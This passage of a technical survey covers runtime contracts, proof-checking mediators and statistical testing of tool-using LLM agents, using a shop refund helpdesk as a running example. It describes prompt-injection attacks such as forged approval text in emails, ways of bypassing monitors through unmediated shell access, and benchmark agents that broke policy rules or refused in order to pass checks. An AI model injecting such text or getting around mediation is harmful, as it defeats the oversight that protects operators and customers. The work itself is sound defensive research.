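| Verified plan | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| The same, with run-time checks | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying the plan removed few violations, and the run-time checks removed the rest. The table has no row for run-time checks without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan adds. A repeat with five runs and only three retries per plan gave Soteria a smaller advantage over AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without plans. Their success rates were 50.8% and 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

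He et al. conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off against each other, but their Toolathlon results only partly support this. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of those tasks without a guard and 18.6% with Soteria. However, only 11.6% of the unguarded runs completed the task without a violation, a lower rate than with Soteria. Planning also raises the cost when a conversation needs a new plan at every turn. On the airline tasks, the average cost with GPT-5.4-mini rose from 3.1 to 12.5 cents per task.

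The verification assumes that each tool's description is accurate. If the refund tool's description lists only two outcomes, paying or changing nothing, the verifier will never check the case where the payment succeeds but the call times out. Soteria aborts a run when a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, but a timeout leaves no result to compare with the description. In the strict mode, the agent stays in the same state after a timeout and may try again, so the shop would still need an idempotency key to prevent a second refund.

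### Calls that carry a proof

ContrAgent and Soteria's run-time monitor check directly whether a call breaks a rule, so they can only enforce rules that a program can decide quickly. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, Ciliberto and colleagues instead require the agent to prove that its call follows the rules. Their mediator, the Airlock, turns each proposed call into a mathematical statement, and a small program checks the agent's proof of that statement before the call runs. The agent may use any method or any other model to find the proof, because an incorrect proof will fail the check.

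The statement covers everything the agent cannot see and everything the tool might do. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the contract's clauses, and let View(*s*) be the part of *s* that the agent sees. Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that, according to a model of the tool, a call with input *i* that starts in *s* can pass through *s*′. If the agent has seen *v*, it must prove for every state *s* of the running contract with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*) that

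(∃*s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)) ∧ (∀*s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) → *C*(*s*′)).

The second half requires the clauses to hold throughout the call as well as at its end. Without the first half, a call that the model did not cover at all would pass, because there would be no *s*′ to check and the second half would hold automatically.

Suppose a clause limits refunds and bank fees to 2,000 euros a day. The agent sees that 1,900 euros have been spent and proposes a refund of 80 euros, for which the model allows a fee of up to 5 euros. The total can reach at most 1,985 euros, so there is a valid proof that the refund stays within the limit. If 1,930 euros had been spent, the refund would take the total over the limit, and no valid proof would exist. Suppose instead that the agent sees only that the total is below 1,950 euros. It would have to prove that the refund stays within the limit even if 1,949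 euros had been spent, which is false. The Airlock would then refuse the refund even if the shop had spent only 500 euros that day.

The state can change during the search for a proof. Until the proof arrives, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step, in which it reads the state and then either waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request specifies how many control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover every state that those steps could produce. If the proof arrives too late, the agent has to submit a new request.

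The control step also lets the Airlock act when the agent doesn't. In the travel contract described earlier, the Airlock holds a 300-euro payment for the agency. If the agent misses the 30-day deadline, the Airlock ends the contract and starts the refund. It can guarantee that the refund procedure starts by the deadline, but not that the bank completes the transfer.

The main result is a theorem that the clauses hold at every instant of a running contract, whatever the agent requests, even if the agent is malicious. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. In their illustrative session, an agent tries to send a passport to an address from a malicious email. The Airlock rejects the call because the recipient is not on the approved list, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack. The paper reports no trials with working agents.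 An agent that can't find the proofs will not finish its task, although it will break no clause. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether agents can find the proofs in time and at an acceptable cost.

The theorem applies to the real world only under assumptions about the tools and their environment:

- The model of each tool includes everything that can happen during a call, including changes that other people make. If the bank charges a fee of 10 euros where the model allows 5, the proof is still valid but no longer protects the budget.
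- The recorded state matches the world. A ledger that shows spending within the limit proves little if the payment service adds charges that nobody records.
- The clauses express what the parties want. A travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, permits a useless trip.

### Actions that bypass the check

All these designs control only the calls that pass through them. If the helpdesk agent can run shell commands and read the payment service's key from a file, it can issue a refund directly, and no contract will apply. The principle of complete mediation, which Ciliberto and colleagues take from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), requires that every access to a protected resource pass through the check that governs it.

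They usually achieve this by running the agent in a sandbox. The sandbox has no network connection, except to the model's provider if the contract allows one, and the keys stay with the mediator. The agent must also have no way to change a call after the check, because the proof covers only the input the checker received. Isolation is sufficient but not strictly necessary. An agent could keep direct access to a service if the models covered everything it could do there and the clauses still held, for instance because its access was read-only.

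Even the permitted connection to the provider can leak information. If the agent runs on an outside company's model, that company receives whatever the agent reads, even without a tool call. The shop therefore has to decide whether the provider may see its customers' data.

The checker also needs an accurate record of what happened. Xiao and colleagues state that ContrAgent's counters rely on the agent software to report events faithfully, and they leave protecting these reports out of scope. If the refund tool retries inside its own code and pays three times but reports a single call, the counter stays at 1. The trace then satisfies the rule "at most one refund per session", even though the shop has lost 160 euros.

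A sandbox around the agent also does not restrict other people and programs that can change the same resource, such as the clerk who refunds a customer by phone. To protect the account, the shop has to route every refund, including those its clerks issue, through the same check.

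## Measuring compliance over repeated runs

A mediator can refuse a bad refund, but it can't make the agent send a confirmation, and no contract covers every mistake. A shop therefore also wants to know how often its agent keeps the contracts. It can't learn this from one run, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. The same email about order 4471 can lead to a lookup in one run and an immediate refund in the next. If the agent pays before the lookup in 5% of runs, a tester who tries the email once has a 95% chance of missing the error.

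Repeated runs let the tester estimate a violation rate, the share of runs that break at least one contract. Like the containment rate, it depends on the mix of cases in the test.

### Four outcomes for one email

Task failure and contract failure can occur together or separately. In this table, the carrier has lost order 4471 and the shop owes the customer 80 euros.

| | Contracts kept | Contract broken |
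|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | The agent looks up the order, obtains approval, refunds 80 euros and confirms | The agent refunds 80 euros and looks up the order afterwards |
| Task fails | The agent looks up the order, sees "lost" and tells the customer that no refund is due | The agent refunds the wrong order without looking up either one |

Separate rates for success and compliance don't show how often the agent achieves both in the same run. If it succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and keeps its contracts in 80, the number of runs in which it does both can be anything from 60 to 80. It is 80 if the same 20 runs fail in both ways, and 60 if no run does. To find the actual number, the tester has to score each run on both.

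### Successful runs that break the rules

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Its own score depends only on the final state of the database. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded traces from it through ContrAgent, using contracts for the 37 policy rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that need facts from the database.

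Each agent attempted each task four times. The cells below give the percentage of tasks that succeeded all four times, the percentage with no violation in any run, and the percentage that met both conditions.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 36.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 88.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 42.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 16.7 / 12.3 |
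| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 / 23.7 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 / 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 / 92.1 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 64.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 14.9 / 12.3 |

Claude 3.7's zeros come from a single rule. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did so in 97 to 99% of its successful traces. Without this rule, the share of tasks that meet both conditions rises to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. In retail, that is nearly every task the model reliably completed.

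The seriousness of the breach depends on the text. "Let me check that for you" is harmless alongside a lookup, but "I have refunded you" is premature alongside a refund call because the payment service hasn't responded yet. The contract treats both alike, so the zero is poor evidence that Claude 3.7 behaved dangerously. Other violations look more serious. In telecom, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful traces. This resembles the premature refund message. A violation rate for each rule is therefore more useful than one total.

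The table also shows that a tester can't multiply the separate rates to find how often both conditions are met. For GPT-4.1 on airline tasks, 40% times 42% gives 17%, but 28% of tasks met both.

All four models came out between February and April 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. But scoring only the outcome has the same weakness whichever model is tested.

### Scoring partial compliance

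Elkoussy and Perez tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, with a score that gives credit for partial compliance. Each rule has a weight, and a run's score is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose the shop gives its lookup-first rule a weight of 5, its limit of one refund per order a weight of 3, and its confirmation rule a weight of 2. The early refund on order 4471 breaks only the lookup-first rule, so it scores 0.5.

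The benchmark has twelve workflow templates, with patterns such as loops and branches. The tools have neutral names like "tool_a" and do fixed integer arithmetic, so a model can't recall the answer from its training. For each task, a program runs the correct procedure to produce the correct answer and a reference trace of 2 to 50 calls. The rules come from that trace, and rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight. Each model completed 360 runs.

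| Model | Mean compliance score | Correct answers | Overall-order checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 43.3% | 68.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 82.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 94.4% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 32.5% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 55.6% | 11.9% |

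DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always found the right answer but rarely made its tool calls in the prescribed order, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure fairly well but was wrong more often than right. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when the procedure is laborious, for example by sending calls together when they should come one after another. The shortcuts were harmless here because these tools have no side effects, but they could do harm if the tools made payments.

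When the checker enforced the rules by blocking a violating call with a warning but letting the agent insist, compliance rose for five models and fell slightly for the two that had scored highest without enforcement. A stricter version ended the run after the agent broke the same rule three times. It had the worst published scores of the three settings for three models, although the number given in the accompanying text is four.

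Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as half of the reward when training Qwen3-4B, a small model. Its correct answers on the benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its mean compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775. Partial credit helps here because a model that breaks some rule in every run would otherwise receive no signal that it is improving.

A mean score is less suitable for deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy. If a shop has twenty equally weighted rules and the agent always breaks only the one requiring the lookup before payment, every run scores 0.95 even though it contains an unverified payment.

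### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes 100 test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is *v* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *v*)^100. At a rate of 1%, the chance is still 37%, so the clean record can't rule that rate out. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%. For *n* clean runs it is

*v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

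| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month could find no violations in 100 test runs and still have up to about 300 violations a month. One violation in the 100 runs would raise the upper bound on the violation rate from 3.0% to 4.7%.

Counting vacuous passes makes the bound look tighter than it is. A run without a refund passes a contract on refunds vacuously, so if only 20 of the 100 runs contained a refund, the bound on violations per refund is 14%. Elkoussy and Perez saw vacuous passes in a separate test, which required every name in an agent's answer to appear in some tool output. A stricter prompt raised the number of passes, but for the larger models this was mostly because they refused to answer, and a refusal contains no names to check.

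The runs also may not be independent. If a tester runs the agent ten times on each of ten emails, and whether it breaks a rule depends only on the email, the test contains ten independent cases and the bound is 26%. Tests on ordinary emails, however many, give no bound for emails that an attacker has written to cause a violation.

When the test does find violations, the tester can report an interval around the observed rate. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *r* in *n* runs and *z* = 1.96, its 95% limits are

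(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With 5 violations in 100 runs, the interval is about 2% to 11%. Unlike simpler formulas, this method also works for small samples and violation rates near zero.

Repeated runs can make an agent look more reliable than it is if the tester counts only the best one. At a success rate of 70% per run, the chance of at least one success in three independent runs is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, while the chance of three successes is 0.7³, or 34%. The 97% is relevant if someone can pick a good result and discard the others, as with drafts of a text. The shop can't discard a refund, so its contract tests should measure how often every run succeeds. Xiao and colleagues require all four runs to be clean for this reason.

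The two figures also depend on how the agent's 70% success rate is spread across tasks. If the agent always succeeds on seven of ten tasks and always fails on the other three, both figures are 70%. The gap between them therefore shows how much of the failure comes from inconsistent results on the same task.

### Stopping a test as soon as the evidence suffices

Runs cost money, and a shop has to test again whenever it changes the prompt, the tools or the model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that about 100 runs per scenario are necessary to detect a fall of ten percentage points in the pass rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. For 50 scenarios at 5 to 15 dollars a run, one check would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. (Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost 227 dollars, or about 3 cents each, so the price varies enormously with the agent.)

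AgentAssay adds a third verdict to pass and fail, inconclusive, which it gives when the evidence isn't yet sufficient. It reduces the number of runs with an adapted form of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The tester picks an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, then recalculates after every run how much better the unacceptable rate fits the results than the other does.

Take an acceptable violation rate of 2% and an unacceptable one of 10%, with the same two risks of error. The ratio starts at 1:

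- A clean run multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92.
- A violation multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5.
- If the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, the agent fails.
- If the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, the agent passes.

An agent with no violations passes after 27 runs. One with a single violation needs 47 runs to pass, and one with two violations in its first five runs fails at the second violation. A fixed-size test with the same error risks needs 65 runs. The thresholds allow for checking the results after every run. A tester who repeats an ordinary test until it gives the desired answer will pass far too many bad agents.

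Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% across three scenarios, though his general estimate of the reduction is about half. The reduction is largest when an agent's compliance is clearly good or clearly bad. If its true compliance rate lies between the two rates the test is set to distinguish, the test can need more runs than a fixed-size test.

AgentAssay also proposes comparing a summary of each trace, such as which tools the agent used and how, instead of a single pass or fail result. In its experiments, this "behavioural fingerprint" detected 86% of changes where a pass/fail test detected none. A changed fingerprint isn't necessarily a fault, however, since an agent that starts to look up orders before paying should have a different one. Replaying recorded traces needs no new runs, which is the basis for the paper's headline saving of 100%. This works for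 testing a new contract on an unchanged agent, but it can't show what a changed agent will do, because the traces come from the old one.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Since no agent complies every time, the required probability can become part of the contract. Bhardwaj did this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, from February 2026. He separates hard conditions, which must always hold, from soft ones, which the agent may break briefly. An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies a contract over a session of given length if, provided the preconditions hold at the start, both of these are true:

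- With probability at least *p*, every hard condition holds at every step.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft conditions that hold falls below 1 − *δ*, it returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

For a helpdesk with *p* = 0.99, *δ* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, at least 99% of sessions must contain no unapproved refund. If the shop has ten soft rules on tone and format, the agent may break one at any time, but if it breaks two, it must recover within three steps. The soft guarantee has a gap much like that of the weaker progress contract. An agent can break two rules at two steps out of every three and still pass, because it recovers in time each time.

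Recovery can make a large difference to the numbers. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If a repair mechanism fixes 95% of violations in time, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%.

But the 95% is based on a weaker standard than the 37%, since it counts a session as a success if its violations were repaired. That is reasonable for tone, but it doesn't help when a payment has already left the account.

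Bhardwaj also models drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its contract. His drift score combines the weighted share of broken conditions with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference. In the model, drift *D* changes as

d*D* = (*α* − *γD*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*.

Here *α* is the rate at which behaviour drifts by itself, *γ* is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. Drift settles around *D* = *α*/*γ*, where the two effects balance. With *α* = 0.02 and *γ* = 0.1, that level is 0.2, and doubling *γ* halves it.

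In the model, *α*/*γ* is the drift's long-run average, and the drift is above it half the time, although Bhardwaj calls it a bound. He derives a separate limit on how often the drift exceeds the average by a given amount. Both results apply to a real agent only if its drift follows the model's equation and someone has measured its *α* and *γ*.

### A baseline that nobody monitors

The experiments in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* cover 1,980 sessions. The central experiment used 420 of these, with seven models acting as financial advisers, each in 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without. With a contract, the agent's prompt included the rules, and a monitor prompted it to correct soft violations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, evaluated each turn against twelve conditions, so the results are less repeatable than those of a fixed program.

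The paper's headline result is that agents with contracts "detect" 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts miss entirely. An agent without a monitor detects nothing, however it behaves, so the comparison doesn't show that the monitor improved behaviour.

Bhardwaj also replayed the sessions that had run without contracts through the same evaluator and found only 0.00 to 0.30 soft violations per session. Either the agents with contracts broke the soft rules far more often, or the replay didn't check all the same conditions and the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. His explanation is that violations stay invisible without a contract, but that can't account for a low count in a replay that applied the contract. So the soft results don't show that contracts reduce violations.

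The comparison is fairer for the hard conditions, where mean compliance was 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without. Mistral Large 3 improved the most, from 83.8% to 88.2%. The monitor logged hard violations without acting on them, so the gains probably came from the rules in the prompt or from the corrections to soft violations. GPT-5.2 broke no hard condition in its 30 sessions with a contract, which supports *p* = 0.90 at 95% confidence but not *p* = 0.95. Supporting *p* = 0.99 at the same confidence would take 299 sessions without a hard violation.

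### What recorded attacks can show

A violation rate also depends on what the trace contains. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using only recorded runs from existing benchmarks. They used AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark described earlier, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful last step. An existing monitor, MonPoly, checked the recordings against five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

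| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% | not reported |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% | 22.0 to 37.8% |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% | 67.7 to 75.7% |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. But the rules also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, which is too often to use them for blocking. If one run in a hundred were an attack, only about 2% of the flagged runs would be attacks. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these general rules to select runs for human review.

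The rules are imprecise because the recordings contain hardly any approvals. The condition "unless someone approved it earlier" almost never applies, so the monitor flags every risky action. A list of forbidden words in tool names would give the same verdicts. An agent that made a legitimate payment in AgentDojo broke the rule as written, but it could not have complied. The benchmark allows only one user message, at the start, so nobody can approve a later proposal.

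Rules work better when they use information that the recordings contain. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags only payments to accounts that don't appear in earlier account data. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, and flags on harmless runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. The second change is a drop from eleven runs to six, since there were only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o. Across all the models, the narrower rule removed 75 flags from 700 harmless runs. Like the similar Dogwood rule described earlier, it works only if outsiders can't write to the records it uses.

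Kekatos and colleagues then counted what a monitor would need to check rules about approval and time. They added τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, as a control. Its policy requires the agent to ask the customer before changing anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the critical action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

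Neither AgentDojo nor STAC records real times or structured changes of state, so they can't test a rule such as "an approval is valid for one hour", and can barely test a rule that requires any approval. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that a benchmark should store for every event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, and the state before and after. They add that the fields alone aren't enough, since an approval field stays empty if no user is there to approve. τ-bench has conversations with a user but no attacks, so it can't measure detection either.

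Results depend at least as much on how specific the contracts are as on the record. Both research teams also used R-Judge, a set of 301 unsafe and 270 safe agent records. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues, with contracts written from R-Judge's own list of risks, caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues took the low figure as a sign that any check on the structure of a trace can find little in R-Judge, since most of the harm lies in the meaning of the text. But the higher figure shows that the limit lies in the five general rules, not in contracts as such. A shop's contracts may fit its own risks less closely than Xiao and colleagues' contracts fit the benchmark.

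## Finding violations and choosing tests by contract coverage

Repeating ordinary tasks shows how often an agent breaks its contracts under ordinary conditions. A tester can also search for conditions that make the agent break one. Paduraru and colleagues search over perturbations, which are small changes to what the agent reads or to how its tools respond:

| Channel | Possible changes | What limits their size |
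|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | paraphrases, reordered instructions, distractors, untrusted text | number of changed tokens |
| External tools | delays, timeouts, corrupted fields, stale results | frequency and magnitude |
| Retrieval | shuffled results, near-duplicate documents, shortened passages | number of changed items |
| Memory | inserted notes, reordered entries, colliding writes | number and size of writes |

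A schedule lists the changes and the steps at which they take effect. The search looks for the schedule with the fewest and smallest changes under which the agent breaks at least one trace contract. Keeping the changes small matters because almost any agent will fail if a tester rewrites its whole prompt. A violation that takes only one timeout and one extra sentence is more likely to happen in live use, and its cause is easier to find.

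### The cost of one violation

The cost of a change is

cost = *c*_tok × *T* + *c*_hook × *N* + *c*_mag × *η*.

*T* is the number of changed tokens, and *N* is the number of faults the tester forces at an interface, such as a timeout on one call. *η* is the size of a change to a response, such as the share of its fields that the tester removes. The cost of a schedule is the sum of the costs of its steps. The formula has no term for reordered search results or memory notes, so the tester has to count those as forced faults or give them a size.

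Paduraru and colleagues leave the three weights open. Suppose the shop sets *c*_tok = 0.05, *c*_hook = 1 and *c*_mag = 5, with a budget of 4 per schedule. The tester wants the agent to refund order 4471 before the policy service has approved it, and tries five schedules:

| Schedule | Cost | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| The policy service times out once | 1.0 | holds; the agent asks again |
| The policy service's answer lacks one of its ten fields | 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 | holds; the agent asks again |
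| The policy service times out once, and the email contains 12 extra tokens claiming that the refund is approved | 1 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.6 | broken |
| The email contains 40 extra tokens claiming that a manager approved the refund | 40 × 0.05 = 2.0 | holds |
| The email contains a forged approval of 60 tokens | 60 × 0.05 = 3.0 | broken |

The violation with the lowest weighted total, 1.6, combines two changes. The timeout alone did no harm. If the shop had set *c*_hook to 3, the same schedule would total 3.6, and the forged approval would have the lowest total. The weights therefore determine which violation the search reports. Token counts are also a crude measure of how much a change matters, since deleting "not" from an instruction changes one token and can reverse a rule.

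Violations that occur by chance can also mislead the tester. If the agent pays early in 5% of unchanged runs, a tester who tries 100 harmless schedules once each will see about five violations that the schedules didn't cause. The tester should therefore repeat both the candidate schedule and the unchanged task before concluding that the schedule caused the violation.

The search can be random or evolutionary, or it can use a learned adversary that picks each change based on a summary of the previous step. Such an adversary can cause a failure in stages, for instance by drawing an agent out of its role and then exploiting the result. Paduraru and colleagues give a formula for its reward, which subtracts a penalty for schedules whose results differ between replays. However, the formula rewards only breaches of step contracts. Taken literally, it would give the adversary no reward for an early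 refund, which breaks a trace contract, so the engineer should reward breaches of trace contracts too.

None of these methods is certain to find a violation, let alone the one that needs the smallest budget. Paduraru and colleagues propose summarising many searches by plotting the task success rate against the budget. A run can complete its task and still break a contract, so the shop should also plot contract compliance.

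### The replay record

After a successful search, the framework stores a replay record, from which a tester can reproduce the run. For the schedule that cost 1.6, it might contain:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Seed | the number that controlled the random choices |
| Tool outputs | the order database returns 80 euros and "lost"; the payment service confirms |
| Retrieved documents | the shop's refund policy |
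| Fault schedule | 12 tokens added to the email at step 1; a timeout at the policy service at step 3 |

The search also reports which contract was broken, at which step and by which agent. Here, the helpdesk agent broke the approval rule by issuing a refund at step 4.

Paduraru and colleagues intend the record to make the run reproducible. This works only if the model gives the same output for the same seed, which outside providers may not guarantee. To reproduce the old trace exactly, the shop can also store the model's outputs. But to test a repaired agent, the model has to generate new outputs, and the agent may then make a call that the old run did not contain. If it queries the policy service a second time, for example, the record holds no answer, so the test needs a stub, a small program that responds in the tool's place.

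The shop combines stored replays and ordinary tasks into a regression suite, which it runs after every change to the agent. Paduraru and colleagues define the regression rate as the share of previously passing tasks that now fail, where passing means completing the task and keeping the required contracts. This rate is above zero even for an unchanged agent. If the agent has a 95% probability of passing each task, about 5% of the tasks that passed the first time will fail the second time. The shop can correct for this by rerunning the old version alongside the new one.

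### Triggered, held and violated

A suite that finds no violations may simply never have created the situations that the contracts govern. Each contract has a trigger, the situation in which it requires or forbids something. After a suite has run, every contract has one of three statuses:

- Never triggered: the situation didn't arise, so every pass was vacuous.
- Triggered and held: the situation arose in at least one run, and no run broke the contract.
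- Violated: at least one run broke the contract.

Contract coverage is the share of contracts with the second or third status. Suppose the shop runs its agent on 20 emails with all tools working, and the agent issues a refund in 14 of the runs:

| Contract | Trigger | Runs with the trigger | Violations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only after approval | a refund | 14 | 1 | violated |
| At most 200 euros per refund | a refund | 14 | 0 | triggered and held |
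| A confirmation follows each refund | a refund | 14 | 0 | triggered and held |
| The potential falls within every 10 steps | a run of more than 10 steps | 0 | 0 | never triggered |
| Faults are contained | a fault | 0 | 0 | never triggered |

No run violated four of the five contracts, but two of those four passed vacuously, so coverage is only 60%. No run lasted longer than 10 steps, so the progress contract would have passed even if the potential had never fallen.

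The containment contract requires something of the agent only if a fault occurs, so even an agent that ignores all error messages would satisfy it in these fault-free runs. A thousand such runs would give a compliance rate of 100% but no information about containment. The tester has to inject a fault and check that it took effect.

After one injected timeout, the containment contract no longer counts as "never triggered", even though nobody has tested how the agent handles stale data. Counting combinations of contract and situation gives a finer measure. With three tools and five types of fault, containment has 15 combinations, and one timeout covers one of them, or 7%.

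A checker's verdict doesn't always show whether the trigger occurred. For example, the automaton for the approval rule ends in *Approved* after an approval, whether or not a refund followed. The engineer therefore has to name each contract's trigger, and the checker has to log it separately. This is hardest for plain prohibitions such as "the helpdesk agent never deletes a customer". If the agent never had a reason to delete one, the clean record is close to a vacuous pass.

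The term "contract coverage" has other uses. Paduraru and colleagues count coverage over stored failures, which leaves out any contract that has always held. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), which concerns generated tests for software, uses the term for whether a generated contract captures the condition that a past bug violated.

### Failure signatures

A long search may produce hundreds of replays, many of them showing the same fault. Paduraru and colleagues label each one with a failure signature of five fields. The replay that cost 1.6 would have this one:

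| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| First violated contract and its severity | approval rule, hard |
| Type of action | tool call |
| Interface | external service |
| Risk of the action | high impact |
| Family of perturbation or fault | external service, prompt |

The last field needs two values here because the schedule combined two families.

The shop then keeps the smallest set of replays that covers every high-severity contract that has failed and representative signatures for each interface and type of action. It adds a few ordinary tasks that the agent passes, to detect a loss of quality. Paduraru and colleagues describe the selection as a set-cover problem, which means finding the fewest sets that together contain every required element.

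Suppose the required elements are six contracts, numbered 1 to 6, and the shop has three replays:

| Replay | Contracts it breaks |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 5, 6 |

The greedy method always picks the replay that covers the most contracts not yet covered. It starts with C, which covers four. Covering the remaining contracts, 1 and 4, requires both A and B, so the greedy suite contains all three replays, even though A and B alone cover all six contracts. If no replay breaks more than four contracts, the greedy method picks at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1, times as many replays as the minimum. Finding the minimum can take extremely long for large collections, but an exact solver can often handle a few hundred replays.

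The problem becomes trivial if each replay counts only for its whole signature. Every replay then covers exactly one element, so the smallest suite contains one replay per signature. From 200 replays with 14 different signatures, the shop keeps 14. It only has to choose which replay to keep from each group, for example the one that reproduces most reliably. If the fields count separately, the choice of replays affects the size of the suite, because one replay can then cover a contract, an interface and a fault family at once.

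The signature also records only the first violated contract. Suppose replay A violates contract 1 first, replay B violates contract 4 first, and replay C violates contract 2 first. Going by their signatures, the replays cover contracts 1, 2 and 4, and the shop needs all three replays to cover those contracts. The count omits contracts 3, 5 and 6, although the same replays violated them too.

This can remove important tests. In one replay, the agent might pay without approval. In another, it might do the same and then email the customer's card number to the courier. The two replays can have the same signature, and if the shop keeps only the first, it loses its only test for the leak. The step records already list every violated contract, so the shop can select tests using the full list. However, a later violation may be only a consequence of an earlier one, so the shop should repair the first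 fault, rerun the replay and check whether the second violation remains.

### Coverage of agents, tools and delegations

Signatures describe failures that have already happened. Coverage can also start from the design of the system, which lists what a test could exercise before anyone runs it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, a paper from May 2026, represent a system of several agents as a graph and define four criteria:

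- Agents: some test reaches every agent that the entry agent can reach by delegation.
- Allowed tools: every agent uses each tool that it may use.
- Restricted tools: for every agent and tool that the design explicitly keeps apart, there is evidence that a test put the restriction to use, such as a refusal or a blocked call.
- Delegations: every permitted handover from one agent to another takes place.

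For restricted tools, the absence of a call alone does not count towards coverage. The same distinction separates a contract that held from one that nothing triggered. If a system has no restrictions, the formula sets this coverage to 100%, so a high score can be vacuous.

One of their examples is an airline helpdesk with separate agents for triage, general questions and seat bookings. It has 3 agents, 2 allowed pairs of agent and tool, 4 restricted pairs and 4 delegations, so a full test suite must cover 13 obligations.

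For each obligation, a language model writes a customer message meant to trigger the required event without naming the tool or the agent. A program runs the message and checks the trace. If the event didn't occur, the model gets the trace and writes another message, up to five in total. In one system, three messages asking for help in Spanish failed because the first agent answered them itself. The fourth mentioned being connected to someone who could help in Spanish, and the handover took place.

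The experiment covered ten systems built with OpenAI's software library for agents, with 403 obligations in total. The model throughout was gpt-4.1-mini.

| Criterion | Obligations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 49 | no separate result |
| Allowed tools | 65 | 45 used (69%) |
| Restricted tools | 248 | 23 forbidden calls attempted (9%) |
| Delegations | 41 | 31 observed (76%) |

(The abstract gives 54 of 75 allowed tools and 36 of 48 delegations. The figures in the table match the results for the individual systems.)

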